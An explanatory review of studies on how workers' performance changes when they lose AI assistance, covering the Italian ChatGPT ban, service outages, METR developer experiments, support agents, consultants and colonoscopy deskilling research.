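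The first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), appeared while the ban was still in force. It looked at releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download. In the first two business days of the ban, users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile were about 50% less likely to publish a release on a given day, a fall of 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. Their output then recovered. Releases are so rare that the true fall could be anywhere from about 10% to 90%. These users' other activity showed no reliable change, and neither did the releases of users without an affiliation. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that people had spent working time finding ways around the ban.

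A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a revision, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reported different results. They followed more than 36,000 users over four working days on either side of the ban and checked whether each user had done anything productive each day. Overall they found no change, except that Italians closed fewer issues, which are reports of bugs or requests for new features. Experienced users' output didn't change either. But less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something during the first two business days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes.

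ChatGPT made many programming mistakes in spring 2023, which may explain why these users improved after losing it. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and readers missed the errors 39% of the time. A beginner might lose an hour to a faulty answer. Kreitmeir and Raschky also say ChatGPT may have been a distraction. In the terms used here, *a* was lower than *u* for these users, so the drop at removal was negative.

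In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for a longer period of 16 weeks: eight before the ban, four during it and four after. They measured productivity as the weekly number of new projects, commits (saved changes to code) and pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project). Italian developers' productivity fell by 6.4% during the ban and then returned to normal. It fell by 15.2% among novices, the quarter of users with the newest accounts, and did not change significantly among users with older accounts.

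| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period after the ban began | Two business days, then the next three | Four business days | Four weeks, then four more with access restored |
| Main measure | Chance of a release that day | Chance of any productive action that day | Weekly count of projects, commits and pull requests |
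| Overall result | Down about 50% for affiliated users, then normal | No change, but fewer issues closed | Down 6.4%, then normal |
| Less experienced users | Fall mainly among older accounts | About 10% more likely to be active, for two days | Down 15.2%; still 8.5% down after access returned |

Bonabi and colleagues estimate a fall of about 8% in the first week of the ban, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change over four days of that same week. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the short window, because software moves through design, coding and testing over weeks. But the length of the window can't explain why the two studies got different results for the same week.

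The studies' different outcome measures might explain why they disagree about beginners. A yes-or-no measure of activity would miss a fall from six commits to three, which a count would catch. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they use counts. The remaining differences are in whom the studies compared. The teams used different comparison countries, and Bonabi and colleagues also matched each country's users on their profiles and past activity. The teams also defined beginners differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky's less experienced group includes every account opened since 2017, about half the sample, whereas Bonabi and colleagues' novices are only the newest quarter. Account age is a rough guide to experience, since a veteran can open a new account. The direction of the effect on beginners is still an open question.

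The 6.4% estimate is probably a little too high. Relative to the comparison group, Italian output in the four weeks of the ban was 8%, 3%, 1% and 7% below its level in the last week before the ban, an average of under 5%. Bonabi and colleagues get 6.4% because they compare the ban with all eight weeks before it, and Italian output relative to the comparison group was about 6% higher at the start of those eight weeks than at the end. That decline could be chance, but the ban didn't cause it. The fourth week of the ban also included April 25, a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. Bonabi and colleagues adjust for the number of working days, but not for people who also took the Monday off because the holiday fell on a Tuesday.

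The estimates understate the ban's effect on ChatGPT users because they average over users and non-users. Neither study had data on who used it. If a third of Italian developers had relied on ChatGPT, a 6.4% fall overall would mean a fall of about 19% among them.

Some of them also got around the ban. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped in Italy within days, and so did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out an effect of VPNs by analysing only the first week, when they assumed few people would have one. That check is weak if people started getting around the ban at once, as Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

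Developers could also still use GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code as a programmer types. Bonabi and colleagues found that productivity fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects written in other languages. They regard these declines as similar, and statistically they are, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if some people had switched to Copilot. The two teams also disagree about whether rival chatbots were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues say that these launched in Europe in July 2023 and May 2024, respectively. If those dates are right, Italians would have needed a VPN to use them as well.

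All three papers found a small drop in performance when developers lost access to ChatGPT. They provide almost no evidence about skill loss, because ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began. Most of these developers had learned to program long before it existed, and few could have forgotten much in four months.

In the four weeks after access returned, the novices' output averaged 8.5% below its earlier level, but the plausible range runs from 17% below to 1% above. Even a real shortfall would not measure what they could do alone, because they had ChatGPT back by then. It could reflect projects they had abandoned in April.

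Bonabi and colleagues also report an 8.4% fall in what they call skill acquisition during the ban, and infer that ChatGPT helps developers learn. They measure skill acquisition by the number of programming languages a person uses for the first time. The fall is statistically weak, and trying a language is not the same as knowing it. In the Trio experiment, everyone used a new library, and the people with an assistant understood it less well.

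### When the service goes down for a few hours

Outages are shorter than bans but far more frequent, so researchers can average over many of them. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers of AI and computing services between January 2025 and October 2026. He then studied people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared public ledger that records every transaction). Some of these programs buy a currency on one exchange and sell it on another a moment later for slightly more. Ethereum records both when someone publishes a new program and when existing programs trade, so Wu could separate writing software from running it.

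During hours when OpenAI's services were down, the creation of new trading programs fell to 68% of its normal rate, with a plausible range of 48% to 94%. A second analysis covered the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic and the three days after it. The number of people releasing a new trading program was 67% of normal on the day of the outage, then 82%, 66% and 123% on the following three days.

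Wu attributes the second dip to the time it takes to build a program. An outage delays programs that are ready for final testing, which would have come out that day, and programs at an earlier stage, which would have come out two days later. The delayed programs then come out together. This explanation fits the pattern, but the rebound on the third day could be chance (its plausible range runs from 0.90 to 1.69), and releases over the four days were still about 15% below normal.

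Programs already in operation kept running during outages, and currency trades of this kind continued at 0.99 of their normal rate. The same developers also kept publishing other kinds of program at about the usual rate, which suggests that the fall in new trading programs was not part of a general slowdown. Wu found a similar split on Base, a faster network built on top of Ethereum. During OpenAI outages, operators there directly published programs at 0.76 of the normal rate, while trading continued as before.

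The result is less certain than it looks, for two reasons. First, fewer than four new trading programs appear per day across Ethereum, so the estimates rest on small counts. Second, programs that close out loans when the borrower's collateral loses value made about half as many transactions during outages as in comparable periods in the full sample, and a quarter as many in a sample that excluded times of wider computing trouble. These programs don't use a chatbot while they run, so the outages most likely happened to fall in quieter markets, though Wu leaves this unresolved. Quieter markets would also give people less reason to write new trading programs, but the steady rate of the currency trades is evidence against markets having been quieter.

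Even if AI outages did cause the whole fall, that would not show that these programmers can't work without an assistant, because someone who expects the service back by the afternoon may reasonably wait for it or do something else. That delay costs money in a fast market, but it isn't a loss of ability. Call-centre workers, by contrast, kept up their faster pace when their assistant went down, and Wu cites this as a sign that they had learned something from it.

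### Losing only the best model

In June 2026 many developers lost one assistant but could immediately switch to another from the same company. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), it was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which was limited to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, but it had filters that sent sensitive requests to a weaker model. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. No customer could use Fable 5 again until July 1.

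Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the label that Anthropic's coding tool adds to pull requests to identify 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those three days. While the model was available, 82% of their pull requests named it. During the suspension, under 1% did, and 75% named Opus 4.8, an older model that scores about 11 points lower on a standard coding test.

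Developers' work barely changed when they lost access to Fable 5. The share of their pull requests that reached the main project within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it, relative to 8,908 developers who had never used it, with a plausible range of 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. They opened 4.8 pull requests a day before its release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. When access came back, they used it for only 27% of their pull requests.

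These numbers are a weak test of whether the model made a difference. About 93% of the group's pull requests were already being accepted before Fable 5 appeared, so a better model had little room to raise the rate. In a sample that Hua examined more closely, developers had merged 95% of their accepted pull requests themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. Acceptance therefore shows that the developer was satisfied, but little about the quality of the code. Developers may also have noticed differences that a count of pull requests misses, such as how often they had to correct the model.

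Still, the comparison suggests that losing one assistant matters little when a nearly equal one is readily available. It did not test work without AI, and three days is too short for anyone to become dependent on a particular model.

### Developers who won't work without AI

A cleaner way to measure any drop in performance is to have the same developers do some tasks with AI and others without. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this in early 2025 with experienced developers of open-source software, which anyone may read and change. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, so taking the tools away would have made these developers faster.

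METR began a second experiment in August 2025, and METR (2026) is largely about why the method had stopped working. The 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience and contributed more than 800 tasks from their own projects. They described each task in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. This time AI seemed to help. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment, and 4% less among the 47 new ones. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates include no effect.

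But developers had begun to avoid the tasks that mattered most to the study. In surveys, 30% to 50% said they were not submitting some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another compared working by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Some were less likely to finish tasks that METR assigned them to do without AI, and one finished none of these. Other developers declined to join the study.

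Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 5 hours each by hand and 4.5 with AI, and two take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 40. If the developer holds back the two long tasks, METR sees 40 hours by hand and 36 with AI, and would conclude that AI saves 10% of the time instead of 50%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. But developers decide which tasks to hold back based on what they expect from AI, and those expectations can be wrong. METR's first study had found self-reported speedups unreliable. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which it thinks contributed to the refusals. Some developers worked on another task while an agent was busy, so they could not say how long either task had taken.

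The tasks that people refuse to do without AI are those where they expect the largest drop in performance when it is removed, so the drop is hardest to measure where it is probably largest. Shen and Tamkin had a related problem. In their first trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and after a stricter warning about 25% still did. They had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings. As more people refuse to work without an assistant, or quietly keep using one, *c* becomes harder to estimate.

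METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and experiments in which it sets the tasks. Setting the tasks would stop people from holding back the ones they dread, but it would not bring in people who refuse to take part.

None of this proves that the developers lost any skill. A task that takes 20 hours by hand may have taken 20 hours in 2022 as well, and someone who can do it may understandably not want to. Showing a loss would require knowing *b*, their unaided speed before they had AI. The ten developers who joined both of METR's experiments did some tasks without AI each time, but they chose those tasks themselves, so a change in their times might only reflect a change in the tasks.

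### Unaided tests of programmers

Programming contests partly avoid this problem, because some ban AI and enforce the ban in person. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces does not enforce limits on AI use, so a strong record there may reflect the user's own skill or an assistant's. Yao therefore checked which users had appeared at two supervised competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics, which admit people through qualifying rounds.

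Yao concludes that the patterns are consistent with qualifying rounds admitting people who use AI to support their practice and shutting out those who use it to replace practice. This matches the difference between the top and bottom rows of the Trio table, but over years instead of minutes. However, the most committed competitors may both practise more carefully and qualify more often. The two contests are for university students and schoolchildren, so the results concern how people build a skill. They don't show what happens to a programmer who had the skill for 20 years and then handed the coding to an agent.

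## Can workers keep what an assistant taught them?

Workers sometimes keep what an AI assistant taught them. The best-known evidence, which is weaker than it first appears, comes from customer-support agents. After a few months with an assistant, they finished chats faster than before they had it, even when it was down. Law students and people practising cover letters also kept some of their gains after researchers took AI away. But consultants who did data-science tasks with ChatGPT were no better than others at answering related questions without it.

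### Support agents whose assistant crashed

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a large software company. Most worked in the Philippines. Their customers were small American businesses, and chats averaged about 40 minutes. Mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, the company gave about 1,600 of the agents an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models. It suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The developer trained it on past chats, labeling those by the company's top performers so that its suggestions would resemble what the best agents wrote.

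Agents got access to the assistant at different times, which allowed a difference-in-differences comparison. Those with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. The least skilled fifth gained 36%, while the most skilled gained nothing and did slightly worse on quality. New agents with the assistant reached 2.5 resolved issues per hour in two months, while agents without it took eight to ten months. These gains don't prove that agents learned, because an agent who pastes in good replies gets the same results as one who has learned to write them.

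Outages help to separate the two. The assistant occasionally failed for a few minutes to a few hours. On September 10, 2020, for example, an engineer's load test crashed it, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the length of chats during outages with that of chats before the agents had the assistant.

Chats during outages were 15% to 25% shorter than before agents had the assistant. Agents were hardly faster during outages after one month of access, but clearly faster after three. Those who had followed its suggestions closely in their first month sped up quickly, even during outages, while those who had mostly ignored them were no faster during outages than before they had the assistant, even after months of access.

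Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the suggestions worked as coaching. Managers met each agent once a week, could review only a few chats, and often just told agents to work faster. The assistant suggested a specific sentence when the agent needed one, and the agent then saw how the customer reacted. An agent who never tries pausing to recap the problem, for instance, never discovers that customers respond well to it. In *The Economics of Generative AI* (2024), Brynjolfsson and Li go further and argue that the outages suggest the assistant did not deskill the workforce.

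### How much do the outages prove?

Taken literally, the results imply that agents worked faster without the assistant than with it. When it was working, chats were only 10% to 15% shorter than before agents had it. The time spent reading suggestions could explain this, but more likely the chats during outages were different. Outages were rare and could affect agents who logged in after a crash but not those already at work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are noisy and that outages are not necessarily random. If the assistant did not slow agents down, they can't have gained more speed without it than with it, so roughly a third or more of the improvement during outages came from something other than learning.

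Easier chats can't readily explain the whole pattern, though, because they would have helped every agent, including those who ignored the suggestions and those who had only just received the assistant. This is the best reason to think that some agents learned something. But agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, and those who followed them closely from the start may have been quicker learners anyway. There were also few outages, so splitting them by months of use and type of agent leaves few chats for each estimate.

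Chat length is also a limited measure of skill. The researchers could not see whether an individual chat solved the customer's problem, and a short chat may mean the agent gave up. Agents also handled several chats at once, so if they took on fewer during an outage, each would have ended sooner without any gain in skill.

Support agents can get faster without solving more of their customers' problems. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba gave an assistant to a random half of 5,940 new support agents for four weeks. Those agents worked faster and got better ratings, but their customers came back with the same problem within three days as often as before. Customers of the top-rated fifth came back more often, although those agents also became faster. Alibaba gave everyone the assistant the day after the trial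 ended, so nobody could observe how agents performed after losing it.

We also can't learn much from the outages about people who hand over most of their work. Even when it was working, the assistant in the American study made no suggestions in 30–40% of chats, and agents followed only 38% of the suggestions they received. The agents were still doing much of the job themselves, so there was little reason for their skills to decay. Bonuses made up an estimated 20–40% of their pay, so they also had a reason to keep trying during an outage, unlike the people in the fraction experiments.

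A company could run a better test by withholding suggestions from randomly chosen chats and recording whether the agent solved the problem. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which examines how teams keep the ability to check automated work, similarly proposes measuring expertise before introducing a system, then testing people without it under controlled conditions. Real disruptions alone can't show what caused poor performance, because a difficult task may cause both the disruption and the poor performance.

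*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a second trial at Alibaba that came closer to this. The trial introduced an AI agent for some types of chat and left the others entirely to people. Workers who had the agent became modestly faster on the chats they handled alone, and customers rated those chats 0.09 points higher than the control group's. The workers may have learned from the agent, or they may have had more time and attention for the remaining chats.

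### Consultants who kept no measurable gain

Management consultants gained more from AI than the support agents did, but the gain did not last once they lost access to it. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton* (2024), Wiles, Krayer and colleagues randomly divided 986 volunteers at Boston Consulting Group into two groups, and 487 finished the experiment. One group got GPT-4 and brief training in using it, and the other got training in using Google and websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Everyone had up to 90 minutes for each of two tasks. The three possible tasks were cleaning data with Python code, answering statistical questions, and building a model to predict football results. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong on its own.

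The consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on coding than those without it, 20 higher on statistics and 18 higher on prediction. In coding they came within 14 points of the firm's own data scientists, who worked without AI. Both groups of consultants then answered five related questions without ChatGPT. One asked for the probability of getting three heads in three coin tosses, and another asked how to filter rows in Python. Depending on the question, the consultants who had used ChatGPT scored between 7.5 points worse and 4.9 points better than the others, and the five differences averaged almost exactly zero.

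Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that makes people stronger until they take it off. The comparison describes the drop at removal well, but the drop doesn't mean that ChatGPT harmed anyone's skills. The ChatGPT users did as well on the questions as the control group, which had just spent up to three hours on the same tasks with web searches, so the loss of skill from using ChatGPT, *c* − *u*, was close to zero. Nobody answered the questions before the tasks, so both groups may have learned a little or nothing at all.

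Five short questions are also a crude test of what someone learns in three hours. A consultant could learn to clean a customer database without getting any better at answering a question about coin tosses. Having people repeat part of the coding task without ChatGPT would have been a better test. The Trio quiz, which covered exactly what people had just worked on, showed a shortfall.

The consultants also failed to learn where ChatGPT goes wrong. After the tasks, its users were 5 to 10 points more confident than the control group that it could solve four problems it almost never gets right.

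### Cover letters and legal memos

*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which practising with AI improved people's later writing without it. In one experiment, 2,238 people first had a short lesson on five principles of clear professional writing, such as "less is more". Some then practised on a cover letter with an AI tool that rewrote it according to those principles, some practised alone, and some did not practise. Everyone then rewrote another letter without AI and with pasting disabled.

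People who had practised with an AI tool later wrote better letters without it than people who had practised alone (*d* = 0.38), even though they had typed only about a quarter as much during practice. The difference was about as large a day later (*d* = 0.41). Practising alone was no better than not practising. In another experiment, people who only looked at a letter the tool had revised improved as much as those who had practised with it, so the tool apparently taught by example.

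These gains are partly due to how Lira and colleagues measured quality. They scored the letters on the five principles that the tool applied, so people could score well by copying its shorter paragraphs and bullet points. The difference was smaller when other people chose which applicant they would rather interview. They picked former AI users 54% of the time and people who had practised alone 50% of the time. Nobody tested whether the skill lasted beyond a day.

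Law professors at the University of Minnesota ran an experiment with about 100 second- and third-year students. A randomly chosen group used AI to write a memo summarising a packet of legal materials. Then, without AI, everyone answered questions about the materials and wrote a second memo applying them to a case. AI improved the first memo by 50% to 70%, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. The students who had used it also did better on later work without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better*, an interview with Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors.

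The professors had not expected this. In a reply on Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog, Schwarcz explains that AI had helped the students understand the materials, which then helped them reason about the case. That benefit concerns one packet, and the trial did not test whether they would understand a different packet better on their own. The Middlebury students who did better a week after using AI had likewise learned more about a topic, which is different from becoming better at a kind of work.

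### When does assistance teach?

Three conditions seem likely to help workers keep what an assistant taught them: they see what happens after they follow a suggestion, the task comes up again, and the method is simple enough to copy. The table compares the studies on these conditions. No experiment has varied them one at a time, so any conclusion is tentative.

| Study | Saw the consequences? | Repeated the task? | Could reuse the help? | Result without the assistant |
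|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, support agents | Yes, in the customer's reply | Yes, for months | Yes, as phrases and questions | Faster than before, but the evidence is weak |
| Lira and colleagues, cover letters | No | Briefly | Yes, as a few rules of style | Better, for at least a day |
| Minnesota law students | No | No, but later tasks used the same materials | Yes, on those materials | Better on the later tasks |
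| Wiles and colleagues, consultants | Partly, when code ran or failed | No | Hardly | No different from web users |
| Chess course | Yes, in the rest of the game | Yes, for 12 weeks | Rarely | Improved less than students without the button |

The results best fit the idea that people keep what they learned from an assistant when they can reuse it on later tasks. Chess students saw what followed each recommended move and played for 12 weeks, but the best move in one position is seldom the best in the next. A support agent who learns to ask two questions before offering a diagnosis can do so with the next customer. Cover-letter writers had little practice and no feedback from employers, yet they improved, because an edited letter shows how to improve the next one.

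This may also explain why effort mattered for the hint users in the fraction experiments and the pupils with GPT Tutor, but not for the cover-letter writers. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a model of how people learn while checking an AI's judgments, distinguishes tasks people can finish by copying the AI's verdict from tasks they have to check themselves. Copying does less harm when the copied work, such as a good letter, also shows how to do the next one.

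The assistant's advice must also include something the worker doesn't already know. The support assistant passed on the habits of the company's best agents, so beginners could learn much more from it than those agents could. A general-purpose chatbot without that training may still teach workers well, but the outage results don't show that it does.

The assistant's most useful help, which is with rare problems, may be the hardest for workers to retain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the assistant shortened chats by about 15% on the problems an agent had met least often and by 10% on the most familiar ones. Agents get few chances to practise a rare problem, such as a wage deduction for child support, so they may never learn to solve it alone. If so, losing the assistant would hurt their performance most on unusual cases, and an average over all chats would hide much of the decline.

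## What happened when doctors and accountants lost a system they relied on?

Once doctors in Poland had started using an AI system, they found fewer precancerous growths on days without it than they had before. Too much else changed in the same months to blame the AI with confidence, and a Norwegian trial found no such fall. The accountants' case has no numbers but gives clearer evidence about skill. After years of using software that did the bookkeeping for fixed assets, experienced staff struggled to do it by hand, and some of their omissions went unnoticed for a year or more.

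### What doctors look for in a colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large intestine, then slowly pulls it back out while inspecting the lining, mainly for small growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the doctor can usually remove them on the spot. If the doctor misses an adenoma, it stays in place and the patient may go home reassured.

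Doctors can't count the adenomas they miss during a routine colonoscopy, so hospitals use the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop or die of bowel cancer after the examination. A letter to the journal Endoscopy, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests this is because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel lining.

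If so, the same detection rate can mean different things with and without AI. Software can raise the rate by pointing out tiny adenomas already in view, without making the inspection more thorough, so it isn't clear how much the extra detections protect patients. A fall in a doctor's unaided rate is more worrying because it may mean the doctor is looking less carefully.

### Four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the Polish study used earlier as a before-and-after example. Four centres were taking part in a trial of software that marks suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. They installed it between November 25 and December 14, 2021, and used it on some dates but not others, so the same doctors worked with and without it.

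The comparison covered examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the software was installed. It left out each centre's first 100 examinations after installation, when the doctors were still getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the software arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) on days without it afterwards. The plausible range for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Most of the doctors did worse, and only four did better. If the patients in the two periods were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more people per 1,000 examinations than before.

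Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise. A comment in the journal that published the study, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called the result the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

The doctors' results *with* the software make that reading less certain. They found an adenoma in 186 of 734 examinations (25.3%), so the drop at removal, *a* − *u*, was only 2.9 points. A few months earlier, without AI, they had found more (28.4%). After adjustment for differences between the patients, this second gap could be chance, but it is still odd, because an earlier randomised trial found that this product raised the detection rate by about a fifth, which would have taken 28.4% to about 34%.

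Three things could explain the 25.3% rate. The doctors may have become less attentive on all days, including those with the software. The software may have done little for doctors this experienced. Or the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find, which would lower both rates even if no doctor lost any skill.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that their result casts doubt on the randomised trials. If the same doctors in a trial examine some patients with AI and others without it, and using AI makes them worse at working without it, the trial measures *a* − *u*, the whole drop at removal. This overstates what the software adds, which is *a* − *c*. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this claim is hard to support without checking in each trial whether the doctors in the comparison groups had been using AI.

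### What else changed that winter

The study had no comparison centres that went without the software, so *c* is missing. This matters more than usual because Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, within six weeks of the installation at every centre. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists who had symptoms or other medical reasons for a colonoscopy. The number of examinations in the study rose 74%, from 795 before the installation to 1,382 in about the same time after it.

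Busier doctors may inspect the lining faster. The researchers had no data on how long each inspection took, which Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, considers an important gap.

The patients also changed. After the installation their median age was 59 instead of 62, and 45% were men, up from 38%. Men are more likely to have adenomas, and younger people much less likely. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both differences and still found a clear fall. However, they adjusted only for whether a patient was over or under 60, so a 45-year-old and a 59-year-old counted the same. They also didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been sent for a colonoscopy.

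The size of the fall varied a great deal between centres. Detection rates in the table are for examinations without AI.

| Centre | Before the software | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

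Without Centre 3, the overall fall shrinks to 4.5 points (24.7% to 20.2%) and is no longer statistically significant. The five women doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance.

Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why the best centres fell furthest. It explains the overall fall less well, because the statistical test already allows for chance. A change in the patients at one or two centres would fit the table about as well as a loss of skill.

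The table also shows that every centre contributed almost exactly 200 examinations before the software was installed, which is a strange coincidence if these were all the eligible ones, as Budzyń and colleagues state. Zhou also finds it unclear how patients were selected, including whether chance alone decided which patients were examined without AI after the installation.

### Lost skill or less attention?

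Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors probably hadn't forgotten how to spot an adenoma. They had decades of practice, the study covered three months, and they still did almost half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a time. They use this argument to rule out a gradual drift unrelated to AI, but it also counts against deskilling in the strict sense.

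The researchers think that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the colonoscopy picture when AI was on, and another in which readers of mammograms (breast X-rays) detected less when they expected AI support. In a letter to the journal, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov suspect that doctors start looking for the software's markings instead of for polyps. Without the software, a doctor with that habit may miss polyps that they could still recognise. The habit might fade once the software was gone for good, without the doctor having to relearn anything.

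In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation. When software reliably does one part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend to others, such as exposing hidden folds of the lining or deciding which growths matter. If this happened, something else should have improved. Budzyń and colleagues counted advanced adenomas, the ones closest to becoming cancer, and found about 0.06 per examination in both periods. Doctors therefore found no more of these, and apparently no fewer, so any loss was probably in smaller adenomas.

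Van de Sande and colleagues conclude that hospitals should measure doctors' results with and without AI separately, and schedule regular work with the system switched off. This advice holds under either reading.

Levartovsky and Kopylov also pointed out that the detection rate leaves out sessile serrated lesions, precancerous growths that look quite different from ordinary adenomas. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that any deskilling could be greater for these lesions, because they take more mental effort to detect. They described their study as a way of generating hypotheses and called for carefully controlled trials to test whether the effect is real.

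### Norway and Japan

The closest thing to such a trial came out in June 2026, and one of its authors, Yuichi Mori, had also worked on the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total. Six had done more than 1,000 before the trial, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

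The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This is the quality measure that Norway's national register uses.

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it but had no measurable effect on the experienced ones. After the software was removed, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. Among the experienced doctors, three had improved and three had got worse.

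Pedersen and colleagues found that the less experienced doctors' gain almost vanished when they compared each doctor with their own earlier results. The doctors appear to have kept about half of it in the group average, but three of the seven did very few colonoscopies in the last phase (14, 17 and 25). Those three had mostly had below-average rates from the start, so their colleagues with higher rates count for more in the final average.

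Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had lost it altogether. They suggest this may explain the different results, because deskilling may fade after the AI is removed. This fits the idea that doctors get into the habit of waiting for the software's markings. But nobody has observed the same doctors getting worse and then recovering, and the Norwegian doctors may never have got worse. The experienced ones gained nothing from the software, so they had little reason to rely on it.

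The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss. Its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one. It counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a loss confined to smaller ones. Doctors estimated the sizes by eye, which is not very reliable.

The study also had no comparison group. On average, the less experienced doctors' last phase came about 17 months after their first, and they might have been expected to improve in that time. If similar doctors without AI would have improved, then these doctors missed some learning by staying level. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies, which makes missed learning less likely but doesn't rule it out.

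*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese hospital for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms. The study compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it, and tracked detection with a running total that shows whether results are drifting up or down. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates improved, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same. Nobody's unaided detection declined over the three years, a far longer period than the Polish study covered.

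The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered a single hospital and that its team included developers of the software. Over three years, training or better equipment could also have raised everyone's results and hidden a small loss of skill.

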